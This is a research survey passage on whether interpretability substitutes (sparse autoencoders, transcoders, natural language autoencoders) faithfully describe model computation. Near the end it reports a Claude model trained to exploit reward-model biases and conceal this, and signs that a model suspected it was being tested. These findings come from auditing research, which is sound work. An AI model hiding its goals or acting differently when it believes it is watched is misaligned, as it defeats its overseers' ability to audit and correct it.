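An ordinary SAE is trained to reconstruct an activation. Other methods put a readable substitute inside the model and train it to leave the model's behavior unchanged. This forces the substitute to keep what later layers need, which training on reconstruction alone does not do. But a network can often compute the same output in several ways, and a substitute that computes it differently from the model misrepresents how the model works.

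### Training an SAE on the output

The ordinary SAE loss counts every reconstruction error by its size, so an SAE may spend latents on parts of the activation that hardly affect the output. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, dropped the reconstruction term. They ran the model with the SAE inserted, as researchers do to measure loss recovered, and trained the SAE alone to minimize

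KL divergence between the outputs with and without the SAE + sparsity penalty.

The table compares three SAEs at layer 6 of GPT-2 small that raise the model's prediction error by similar amounts. The model's own error is 3.139.

| Type of SAE | Active latents per token | Latents in use | Increase in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
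| End-to-end, with a penalty on later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The end-to-end SAE needs far fewer latents, but it may reproduce the model's outputs through a different computation. Suppose layer six represents "Mars" and later layers look up its color. Suppose the model also has a direction for stop lights, which some other later layer turns into "red". An SAE that replaced the Mars representation with the stop light direction would leave the answer and the KL divergence unchanged, even though its latent had nothing to do with planets.

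Braun and colleagues anticipated this risk and found signs of it. The end-to-end SAE changed activations in later layers much more than the ordinary SAE did. End-to-end SAEs trained from different random seeds also learned quite different latents, which suggests that many dictionaries can produce the same outputs.

The third SAE in the table addresses this with an extra term in the loss, proportional to

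the sum over later layers of ‖activation with the SAE − original activation‖².

The added loss term penalizes the substitute for representing a stop light at layer seven where the model represents Mars. With this term, the end-to-end SAE's errors in the later layers came close to those of the ordinary SAE, and its latents became much more consistent across seeds. The consistency is better evidence than the low errors because nothing in the loss rewards agreement between seeds. Later activations were an independent check before the change, and the end-to-end SAE did badly on it, but now that they are in the loss, training should produce low errors there anyway.

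Braun and colleagues also defend training on the KL divergence, arguing that a good explanation should account for as much of the model's performance as possible. That is a reason to train on it, but a low KL divergence after that training can't show that the explanation is right.

### Replacing the computation

To draw a circuit, researchers need to know how one latent affects another, which is difficult with SAEs. Each transformer layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each position using thousands of nonlinear units called neurons. Because neurons are nonlinear, the effect of one SAE latent on another through an MLP depends on what else is active.

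A transcoder avoids the problem by imitating the MLP. It takes the MLP's input x and predicts the MLP's output from a few active latents:

MLP(x) ≈ W_dec σ(W_enc x).

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) reports that transcoders did at least as well as SAEs on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested both on a model built so that each MLP output is a sum of a few known vectors. The transcoder's directions matched these vectors about 53% more closely than the SAE's. Such a sparse model suits a transcoder well, but the result shows that learning to imitate an MLP can recover the vectors that make up its output.

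A substitute can also add parts that the MLP doesn't have. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained transcoders on a network that computes the absolute value of each number in a list as |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The transcoders normally found these two units for each number. Olah then made 5% of the training inputs identical, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder learned a latent that recognized this one input and produced the whole answer, although the network processes the input like any other. The sparsity penalty is lower for one active latent than for three, so training favors memorizing the input.

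Olah argues that researchers underestimated what changed when they moved from SAEs to transcoders. In his view, an SAE dictionary that people can understand is at least a valid description of what an activation contains, though this is generous to SAEs given how much their dictionaries vary between seeds. But a transcoder is also meant to describe how the model computes, and that description can be wrong even when every latent is easy to understand and the reconstruction is accurate.

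### Cross-layer transcoders and circuit diagrams

Models often strengthen the same concept over several layers, and ordinary transcoders give each layer its own copy of it. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", they produce a path of seven Copenhagen latents in a row. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced cross-layer transcoders to shorten such chains. Each latent reads from the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. If z₁, z₂ and so on are the latents' activities at each layer, the predicted MLP output at layer three is

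ŷ₃ = W₁→₃ z₁ + W₂→₃ z₂ + W₃→₃ z₃.

Training minimizes the squared error of these predictions, summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs of an 18-layer model in this way, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of prompts in a set that excluded the easiest ones.

They then draw an attribution graph for a single prompt. Its nodes include the active latents, and each edge shows how much one latent directly adds to another, which is the first latent's activity times a weight. This weight is well defined only because they hold the model's attention patterns fixed. For one prompt about capital cities, the average path from input to output has 2.3 steps in such a graph, compared with 3.7 in one built with ordinary transcoders. The Texas feature in the Dallas experiment came from a graph of this kind.

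### A two-step circuit that looks like one step

Some of those missing steps may be real. In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 paper, Georg Lange and colleagues set the weights of a small network by hand so that they would know the true circuit. The network has four inputs, a, b, c and d, each +1 or −1, and determines whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. The first layer compares the members of each pair:

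e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1).

The second layer combines the results:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1).

If a = 1, b = −1, c = 1 and d = −1, then e and g are 1, f and h are 0, and i is 1. If c and d are equal instead, only e is 1, so i is 0. The true circuit therefore goes from the inputs through e, f, g and h to i.

Lange and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure toward sparsity, it reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly using eight first-layer latents and none in the second layer. Four of the latents each detected one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four handled cases in which a pair matched. Detecting a particular input takes only one step. For example, when each variable is either 1 or −1,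 ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) is 1 if a and c are 1 and b and d are −1, and 0 for the other 15 inputs.

In the resulting diagram, e, f, g and h feed into nothing, and i is computed directly from the inputs. An ordinary transcoder trained on each layer also reconstructed everything perfectly, but its second layer read from e, f, g and h, as the model's second layer does. Comparing outputs on the 16 inputs cannot distinguish the two.

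Olah suggests that this sort of error should be limited because a transcoder has to match the model at every layer. By analogy, two sorting algorithms that must have the same memory contents after every step are probably the same algorithm. The argument is reasonable for ordinary transcoders, which must predict each MLP's output from the state just before it. It is weaker for cross-layer transcoders, which can write the correct second-layer output using latents that read only the original inputs. The outputs then match at every layer, even though the transcoder's second step never uses the result of its first.

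### Why the loss favors the shortcut

In the design by Ameisen and colleagues, the sparsity penalty for each latent is proportional to

tanh(c × length of the latent's decoder vectors, joined end to end × the latent's activity),

where c is a constant. Joining vectors makes their combined length grow slowly. Two vectors of length 1 have a joint length of √2, and ten have a joint length of √10. The tanh function also levels off at 1, so extra length soon costs almost nothing. With c and all activities set to 1, the penalties are:

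| | One latent writing to every layer | A separate latent for each layer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | 0.89 | 1.52 |
| 10 layers | 1.00 | 7.6 |

Having an active latent write to more layers therefore adds much less to the loss than activating another latent. A shallow circuit usually needs a larger dictionary, but the loss penalizes only active latents, and a very large lookup table can have only one or two entries active at a time.

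With ten pairs instead of two, however, the answer would be true for 1,024 inputs. A lookup table would need one latent for each, while the real circuit would need only 21 neurons. Lange and colleagues accept that lookup tables may not be feasible in larger problems, which could force a transcoder to learn the intermediate steps.

Readers of an earlier version of the paper questioned whether the error matters if the reconstruction is perfect. One cared only if it led to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested trying values other than +1 and −1. Such inputs can expose the shortcut. For a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 1, the network gives i = 1, but latents of the form above give 0. Lange agreed that a faithful substitute should also match on new inputs, but considered this insufficient. Repeated addition and long multiplication are different procedures, even though they give the same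 product for every pair of whole numbers. The difference is harmless to someone who only wants to predict outputs, but for someone who wants to know whether a model carries out the intermediate steps of a calculation, the diagram would be wrong on every input.

### Signs of the same problem in language models

The evidence for language models is indirect because nobody has a ground-truth circuit for one. Lange and colleagues trained cross-layer and ordinary transcoders on GPT-2 small. The cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active latents in its first layer as in later ones, while the ordinary transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In diagrams for Gemma-2-2B, nearly all of the cross-layer transcoder's contribution to the top prediction came from the first two layers. With ordinary transcoders, the contribution built up roughly evenly with depth.

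The penalty should produce both patterns, but they would also appear if the model computed a concept early and then only amplified it, which is the case cross-layer transcoders are meant to simplify. The two Gemma transcoders also came from different research groups, so other differences in training may have contributed.

A more specific comparison used the MIT software license, in which "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" comes before "sell". With ordinary transcoders, one group of latents promoted forms of "sell" and another promoted present-tense verbs in general. When the researchers suppressed the second group, Gemma predicted "selling" instead, and it did the same on a license they had made up. The cross-layer transcoder had no counterpart to the second group, and its diagram implied that the model had simply memorized the text.

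The steering results favor the first account, because those directions clearly influence the verb's form outside the memorized text. But these results aren't conclusive. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the intermediate step might be an artifact of the ordinary transcoders and that the model might really use a lookup table.

Ameisen and colleagues noticed a possible case too. In the Copenhagen example, the ordinary transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark latents strengthening each other over several layers. The cross-layer diagram can't show this loop, so they write that the diagram is unfaithful if the model contains the loop.

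One possible remedy is to add up the lengths of a latent's decoder vectors instead of joining the vectors and taking the length of the result. A reader who tried this on Qwen 3 saw little change in how latents were spread over the layers. The tanh may be part of the reason, since a latent whose penalty is already close to 1 can write to more layers with almost no added penalty under either method.

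### Error terms

Ameisen and colleagues' attribution graphs show where their substitute fails to reproduce the model. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* defines an error term as the difference between an activation and its reconstruction from the latents. In an attribution graph, this difference becomes an error node, which affects other nodes but has no inputs. Adding these errors back makes the substitute match the model exactly on the prompt being analyzed. This match holds by construction, so it isn't evidence about the mechanism.

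Error nodes are useful warnings about missing pieces, but they measure only what the substitute failed to reproduce. When a prompt asked for malware in scrambled spelling, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, and the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused. The Boolean transcoder, by contrast, reproduced everything, so its diagram would have no error nodes and would look complete despite the missing step.

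*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) relies on agreement in this way. It reports that one type of circuit was absent from its diagrams of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, and it rules out the quality of the decomposition as the reason because the substitute chose the same token as the model 98.7% of the time. Such high agreement makes it unlikely that the substitute was too crude, but the Boolean transcoder left out a step even though it agreed with its network 100% of the time.

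### What perturbing the original model can show

The stronger defense is to change a latent's contribution in the original model and check whether the rest of the model responds as the diagram predicts. Ameisen and colleagues did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer to 36 + 59. Suppressing the latents for a final digit of 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 in the last place. Suppressing the latents for a final digit of 9 changed it to 91, although adding 6 and 6 in the last place would have given 92.

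In broader tests on the 18-layer model, covering 20 prompts, the influence of one latent on another in the diagram had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the real effect of removing the first. When the substitute and the model were given the same perturbation, their changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. So the diagrams predict nearby effects fairly well, but distant ones much less well. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) likewise found that intervening on the latents and paths in such a diagram changed the output substantially more than random interventions.

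These tests are less demanding than they look because a perturbation is "nearly forced" to confirm a direct edge, as Ameisen and colleagues explain. The edge's weight already measures how much one latent's output vector adds to the next latent's input. The real test is whether effects also appear further along the path, and a transcoder that shortens paths leaves fewer of these effects to test.

In the Boolean network, the diagram would pass the usual check. Suppose a = 1, b = −1, c = 1 and d = −1, and we suppress the latent that recognizes this input. Its contributions to e and g disappear, so the real second layer computes i = 0, and the answer changes as the diagram predicts. To reveal the missing step, we would have to leave the latent active and hide e and g from the second layer. According to the diagram, this should make no difference, but in the real network i falls to 0. Lange and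 colleagues recommend cutting the connection between two layers in this way to distinguish a multi-step circuit from a concept that several layers merely amplify.

Removing a latent can also mislead, because it may have no effect even when the latent is part of what the model uses. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) removed latents of cross-layer transcoders one at a time and found no effect for most of them, because other latents were redundant with them. On average, only about 185 had any effect in Gemma-2-2B.

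### Comparing transcoders with the model's own neurons

Another check is to compare Jacobians, because two mechanisms that agree on an MLP's output can still respond differently to small changes in its input. On Olah's repeated input, each output of the real network depends only on the corresponding input, but the memorizing latent makes the first three outputs depend on all of the first three inputs. Penalizing this mismatch largely removed the memorizing latent.

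In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) applied the comparison to ordinary transcoders for language models and found that some latents are close copies of single MLP neurons. In late layers of the Gemma 3 models, these copies account for 58% to 83% of all latent activity. At one such layer of the 4-billion-parameter model, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the MLP's. The neuron copies alone reached about the same similarity, compared with only about 0.05 for all the other latents together.

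The other latents were also less repeatable. In a transcoder with about a million latents, only 22,000 reappeared after retraining from a different seed, and nearly half of those were neuron copies. Much of what a transcoder adds to the neurons therefore seems to improve the reconstruction without following the MLP's computation. Olah cautions that a perfect Jacobian match isn't the right goal, since a model in superposition has side effects that a clean explanation should leave out. Those side effects may account for a score of 0.3, but less plausibly for one of 0.05.

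Shabalin and Piotrowski have only preliminary results for cross-layer transcoders, from two small models. The more a latent writes to later layers, the less it resembles any neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. This fits the account by Lange and colleagues, but a latent that correctly summarizes several layers would not resemble a single neuron either.

If neurons account for most of the faithfulness, researchers could trace circuits through them directly. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons and fitted one linear map to correct their combined output. This kept the model's predictions closer to the original, measured by KL divergence, than transcoders did. But they had trained the map partly on that same measure, so the better evidence is that, in late layers, the neurons matched the MLP's Jacobian at least as well as the transcoder did even without the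 map. A weakness of neurons is that many respond to several unrelated concepts. Transcoders had latents for 75.6% of a set of two-word phrases, while almost none of the phrases had a corresponding neuron, although it is unclear whether the model itself represents those phrases separately.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced questions like the Dallas one through neurons. They found small groups of neurons that map a city to its state, and steering these groups changed the answer. These neurons are part of the model itself, so they can't be artifacts of training a substitute. But choosing which neurons to keep can still produce a misleading explanation. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* presents evidence that a small circuit found by pruning a model can perform the task even though the original model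 doesn't use it.

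## Do written descriptions of activations report what the activations contain?

Lenses, including the Jacobian lens, return single tokens, and sparse autoencoders return directions, so a person still has to interpret them. A verbalizer returns sentences that anyone can read. But it is a complete language model that contains a lot of knowledge about the world and is good at guessing, so it can add far more structure of its own than a lens's matrix or an autoencoder's dictionary can.

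### Two kinds of verbalizer

One kind of method has a model answer questions about an activation. Researchers run a target model on some text, copy an activation, and insert it into a second model in place of the vector for one of that model's own tokens. They then ask the second model a question such as "What is the name of the city?" Patchscopes needs no training if the two models are copies of each other. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the second model to answer questions about activations, using questions whose answers the researchers know from the target model's input.

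Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) need neither questions nor answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced them at Anthropic in May 2026. An NLA starts as two copies of the target model. The verbalizer receives a single activation h and generates a text z of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one that h came from, receives the text alone and returns a vector. Training minimizes

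average of ‖h − reconstructor(z)‖².

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. It generates several texts for the same activation, and training makes the texts with smaller reconstruction errors more likely. The NLAs in the paper explain 60% to 80% of the variance in activations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that this objective doesn't force the text to be readable, or even to "bear any semantic relation" to the activation. If a trained NLA's verbalizer swapped "red" and "blue" in everything it wrote, and the reconstructor swapped them back before processing the text, every reconstruction would stay the same, and so would the loss. The same is true of any reversible rewriting, including one that turns every explanation into gibberish.

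The text stays in plain English mostly because of how the models are trained before reinforcement learning. The researchers first train both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and a KL penalty then discourages the verbalizer from drifting away from that style during reinforcement learning. In some early runs without this preparation, the text became garbled while the explained variance went up. A weakness of the summaries is that Opus 4.5 wrote them from the input text without seeing any activation. It was told to work out what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the point where the text ends. The verbalizer therefore begins by imitating plausible guesses, and this stage alone brings the explained variance to between 0.3 and 0.4.

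Anthropic's announcement for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), calls an explanation good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. By that definition, the version with "red" and "blue" swapped is just as good as the original. The announcement acknowledges that explanations can be wrong and recommends reading them for recurring themes and confirming findings with other methods.

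### What a verbalizer can do from the input text

Researchers usually have the text that produced an activation, so a description is useful only if it adds something to that text. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2026, first released in 2025), Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested whether question-answering verbalizers do this. They used factual questions from earlier work on verbalizers, such as which currency a country uses or which sport an athlete plays. As a baseline, they gave the same language model the input text and the question, with no activations.

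On Llama 3.1 8B, LIT and the text-only baseline each answered 64% of the questions correctly, and Patchscopes answered 38%. On Ministral 8B, the baseline answered 68% correctly, LIT 61% and Patchscopes 27%. High accuracy on these questions is therefore not evidence that a verbalizer has found anything in the target model beyond that model's input.

The verbalizers were never given the text, though, so they must have got the subject of each question from the activations. Li and colleagues trained another model to reconstruct the input text from all the activations at layer 15, then gave the reconstructed text to an ordinary Llama, which also answered 64% of the questions correctly. A verbalizer could do the same thing internally, by extracting the words "United States" from the activations and then using its own training to supply the dollar. Reconstruction worked less well from a single token's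 activation, matching Patchscopes on only about half of the question types.

To test whether the answers come from what the target model learned or what the verbalizer learned, the researchers invented people with six attributes each, such as a country of origin and a favorite food, and trained only the target model on biographies of them. The table shows accuracy averaged over the six attributes for the Llama models.

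| Invented facts | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes that fit the person's name | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| The same attributes, shuffled between people | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Made-up names and made-up attributes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When attributes fitted the names, LIT gave the right country 72% of the time for people absent from its training data. After the attributes were shuffled, that fell to 3%. When the verbalizers received activations from the model trained on shuffled facts, their answers matched the original attributes better than the ones the target had learned, which shows that they were inferring answers from the names. Patchscopes did better on shuffled facts mainly for sports and board games. Li and colleagues attribute this to luck, since these categories have few possible answers and Patchscopes counts as correct if any of its many outputs contains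 the right one.

They also reversed the setup by training the verbalizer, but not the target, on the made-up people. A verbalizer that only reported the target's knowledge would now get everything wrong. LIT got 27% right on average, slightly more than the 24% it got when both models had learned the facts. Each attribute had at most ten possible answers, so some of the correct answers were guesses, which also don't report what the target knows.

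These experiments show that the answers often did not come from the target, but they don't show that the target's activations contained the right answers. The activations came from layers 1 to 15, where the model may have stored only the name of a planet, for example, and not yet looked up its color. The score of zero on made-up attributes also reflects a hard test, because a verbalizer would have had to produce words it had never encountered. A verbalizer that answered "I can't tell" might have been right in many of these cases but would have received no credit.

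NLAs avoid part of this problem because they aren't asked questions. A verbalizer asked whether a model thinks its user is Russian can guess yes from the question. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and its NLA mentioned Russian, unprompted, long before the answer began. This led researchers to look for and find training examples with translated prompts and untranslated answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that such unprompted mentions are stronger evidence, though they accept that a verbalizer could still infer things the activation doesn't encode.

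### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction tests whether a text identifies an activation, which is a different task from describing it. Suppose an explanation contains the claims that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right vector. If so, the second claim makes no difference to the score, whether or not it is true. Replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only to the extent that the new wording moved the reconstructed vector.

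The NLA paper contains two kinds of evidence that might answer this question. One comes from an experiment in which the researchers deleted single claims about the input text from explanations and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did more damage than deleting false ones, so the reconstructor is somewhat sensitive to truth. But deleting false claims related to the text also did more damage than deleting unrelated false ones. Šekrst and Geld point out that one would expect this order if the score rewards closeness to the topic, since true claims are usually the closest. The experiment also did not test claims about what the model was doing, and the results for individual claims were noisy.

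In another experiment, the researchers steered the model by editing an explanation. Claude Opus 4.6 was partway through a couplet that it would normally finish with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation and edited related words to match. They then ran the old and new versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. This worked about half the time, and the couplet then usually ended in "mouse" or "house". In a toy setting where a prompt offered a reward for even numbers, changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made the model give odd numbers more often.

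The number experiment is stronger evidence, because the edit changed the model's answer without naming a new answer. But the result depended on small details of the setup, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Claude's public interface. Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited words affected the model, but reply that the check came from watching the model's behavior. The reconstruction score would have been just as high for any wording that produced the same vector.

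Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured how well reconstruction separates true accounts from false ones. The experiment used a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. For each of 40 real conversations, it compared the verbalizer's account of an activation with up to eight alternatives. The reconstructor turned every account into a vector, and the original account won a comparison if its vector was closer in direction to the real activation than the alternative's.

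The original description won all 320 comparisons against descriptions of activations from other conversations. It won only 56% to 64% of comparisons against copies of itself with one, two or four claims falsified, where chance is 50%. With a single false claim, it won 60% of the time (95% confidence interval 47% to 73%).

One original account stated that the user was asking about trademark compliance, and the false version changed "trademark" to "copyright". On average, falsifying one claim in this way increased the angle between the reconstruction and the real activation by 0.06 degrees. Using an account of a different activation increased it by about 24 degrees. A light paraphrase that kept every claim true increased it by 1.8 degrees, more than falsifying a claim did. The reconstructor picked out the right activation from all 40 about 95% of the time, whether it was given the original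 account or the false version.

The experiment assumes that the verbalizer's original account is true, which could make the result look worse than it is. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) had a language model check explanations from a released NLA for the same Qwen model against the source text. The text contradicted or failed to support 92.6% of the claims. Some of those claims may be reasonable guesses about what comes next, which the preceding text can't confirm. Even so, many of Denamganaï's comparisons may have set one false claim against another, which would push the result toward 50%. The experiment also tested only claims about the conversation, which anyone can check by reading it, and not claims about what the model plans or intends.

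### An audit of individual claims

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* tests only whether the reconstruction depends on a claim at all, so it doesn't need to assume that the original account is true. The audit covered 1,517 specific claims from the explanations of a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. A language model picked out the claims and replaced each one with a false or different alternative, leaving the rest of the explanation unchanged. The edited text was then passed to the reconstructor, and a claim counted as grounded if the edit lowered the reconstruction score by more than a chosen threshold.

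The score is the cosine similarity between the reconstruction and the real activation, rescaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

score = (cosine − chance cosine) / (1 − chance cosine).

The explanations scored 0.84 on average. Only 2.1% of the 1,517 claims, or about 32, were grounded at a threshold of a 0.05 drop. The share was 4.2% at a threshold of 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10.

Such a test depends heavily on the quality of the edits. The model used for the audit made valid edits 99% of the time. In an initial comparison, an alternative model did so only 68% of the time. It often rewrote surrounding words too, which made about seven times as many claims look grounded.

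In further tests, paraphrasing the explanations lowered the score from 0.84 to 0.75, and masking words like "the" and "of" lowered it to 0.72. Masking the content words lowered it to 0.04. So the score depends on the content of an explanation, but very little on any one claim. One would expect this if many claims convey the same general topic. If an explanation mentions a dynasty, a king and a royal chronicle, the text is still recognizable as royal history after the king's name is changed.

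The 2% figure therefore doesn't measure how many claims are true, because a true claim can fail the test when other claims make it redundant, and a false one can pass. In a control where the experimenter knew that the activation encoded a certain topic, the test detected it only 28% of the time. But the activations seem to hold few specific facts about the input, since a probe recovered these only about a third as accurately as the general topic. A verbalizer that adds names and quotations to the right topic is probably making many of them up, and a reader can't tell which ones from a score of 0.84.

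A different failure appeared in the same work, in small artificial models trained on stories with a known name, place and object. In one story, Mia goes to a forest with a compass. The explanation put her at a market with a mirror but still scored 0.94, and changing either false word made the reconstruction worse. The verbalizer and reconstructor had developed a private code in which false words carried real information, much like the swap of "red" and "blue". Such codes appeared in all five standard training runs. When an independently trained reconstructor replaced the original, the score no longer depended on most of the coded words but still depended on the true ones.

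The larger NLAs show little sign of private codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased explanations, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French, and the explained variance fell only slightly each time. This is good evidence that the text conveys information through its ordinary meaning. It doesn't show that the individual statements are true, because a false statement remains false when it is paraphrased.

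### Tests with known hidden facts

Anthropic advises confirming findings by other methods, but this is hardest in the cases where it matters most, such as a hidden goal or an unspoken suspicion. Šekrst and Geld note that in these cases there is usually nothing to check the explanation against. One response is to build models with a secret that the experimenters know, so that they can check the explanation against it.

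In one such test, the researchers used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit the biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. It had learned about these biases from invented documents and had also learned to hide that it was exploiting them. An automated investigator then tried to find the common cause of its odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. Anthropic reports that the investigator succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and no access to the training data, and less than 3% of the time without an NLA.

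The result shows that NLAs can help in an investigation. It is weaker evidence that the activations contained the secret, because the verbalizer started as a copy of the altered model and so had been trained on the same fake documents. It could have detected the chocolate in the activations and produced the rest from that training. But NLAs trained at a later layer described specific habits and not the reward model. This counts against that explanation, because a verbalizer that drew only on its training should have been able to mention the reward model at either layer.

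Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used NLAs to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. Explanations showed such signs for 26% of problems in a standard coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. In all eleven evaluations, making test prompts more realistic lowered the measured suspicion or left it unchanged. But Šekrst and Geld point out that the same would happen if the activation encoded only that the prompt looked artificial. The verbalizer might also recognize a familiar benchmark and add the word "evaluation" itself.

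In November 2026, Bazzani and Mossing published more demanding tests in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B and asked the same model for three things that it often can't work out from a text: the age group of a blogger, the period of a book, and the native language of someone writing in English. For almost all of 32 ways of asking, Qwen answered more accurately from NLA explanations of a few activations than from the text itself.

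This comparison, which the question-answering verbalizers failed, shows that an NLA can bring out information that the model doesn't give when asked directly. It doesn't settle whether the conclusion came from the activation or the verbalizer. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, could infer a good deal of this from the text alone, so the text contains clues that a verbalizer could learn to use. For practical auditing, the source of the conclusion may not matter much.

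Another of their tests measures whether the NLA's explanation reveals why Qwen made a mistake. Qwen saw 30 multiple-choice questions with a mark next to the right answer, then one with the mark next to a wrong answer. When it got the last question wrong, the researchers removed the mark and asked again, to find out whether the mark had misled it. A judge then had to tell from the explanation whether it had. The judge can't tell from the input text alone, because that doesn't show what Qwen would have done without the mark. Scores on this test stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 training steps, and none of the changes to the NLA helped. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances.

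They also repeated all their tests throughout training and averaged the results over twelve runs. Every score rose sharply in the first 100 steps. After that, the NLAs kept getting better at revealing secret words trained into models and at naming concepts injected into activations. But they got worse at identifying the period of a book and the method a model had used to solve a math problem, even as their reconstructions continued to improve. Bazzani and Mossing think that details more useful for reconstruction may replace less useful ones. Choosing the NLA with the best reconstruction score would therefore give a worse tool for some of these tasks.

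### Fewer false claims

To reduce false claims, Bazzani and Mossing had a language model compare the explanations with the source text for the last 50 steps of training, rewarding true claims and penalizing false ones. The share of accurate claims rose substantially. The main drawback was that the NLAs became less sensitive to injected concepts. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the explanations became vague and full of hedges. Because the judge had only the source text, this method improves claims that a reader could already check, but it can't directly correct claims about the model's reasoning.

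Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction itself. They first retrained NLAs for three open models with the standard recipe. As the explained variance rose, false or unsupported claims and badly written sentences became more common, but a language model could also answer more questions about the source from the explanations. In Anthropic's own NLAs, the rate of false claims had stayed roughly flat.

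Their proposed cause is a limit on what the standard score can reward. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be any of four vectors, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), and the text states correctly that it is horizontal. The reconstructor must return one vector of length 1. If it returns (1, 0), the squared error is 0 half the time and 4 half the time, for an average of 2. Without the text, the same guess gives errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2. The text has ruled out half the possibilities, but the score hasn't changed. In general, for vectors of length 1, the best achievable error is

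2 − 2 × (length of the average of the vectors that fit the text),

so a text gains nothing from information that leaves this average unchanged.

Flow-NLA trains the reconstructor on the whole distribution of activations that fit a text. The reconstructor receives the text and a copy of the activation partly hidden by random noise, and has to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1), the word "horizontal" identifies which one was the original. Averaged over noise levels, the word provides about log 2, or 0.69 nats, of information, the amount gained by halving the possibilities.

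The table shows the share of claims that the source text contradicted or did not support.

| Target model | Released NLA | Standard recipe, retrained | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | none | 81.3% | 72.8% |

Accuracy on questions about the source stayed within one percentage point of the standard recipe, so the explanations did not become more reliable simply by containing less. Despite the improvement, most claims are still unsupported. It's also unclear why the method works. The example with four vectors shows that the standard score doesn't account for some useful information, but not that it encourages false statements. Flow-NLA doesn't remove the basic problem, because a verbalizer that consistently wrote "vertical" for horizontal vectors would get the same reward once the reconstructor had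 learned the convention.

### Training the model to be decodable

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* also tried to reward a verbalizer for grounded claims. The reward went up, but the audit found no more grounded claims than before, because the verbalizer had mostly learned to merge and rearrange its sentences. The proposed alternative, RECAP, changes the target model instead. While the model trains, small linear classifiers try to read chosen facts from its activations, and the model learns to keep those facts readable:

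loss = error in predicting the next token + w × error of the classifiers,

where w sets how much the classifiers count. Newly trained probes then check whether the facts are really there, since the original classifiers could have developed a private code with the model.

In the artificial stories, this worked almost perfectly. New probes recovered the chosen facts every time, newly trained NLAs reported them correctly, and the private codes disappeared. The results were more modest for Pythia-160M, a small language model that the researchers trained to keep track of which of 64 common words had appeared recently. About 44% of a new NLA's claims that one of these words was in the text were correct, compared with 6% for an ordinary version of the model. A probe on the same activations was considerably more reliable than the NLA's text, so the verbalizer still failed to report much of what the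 activations contained.

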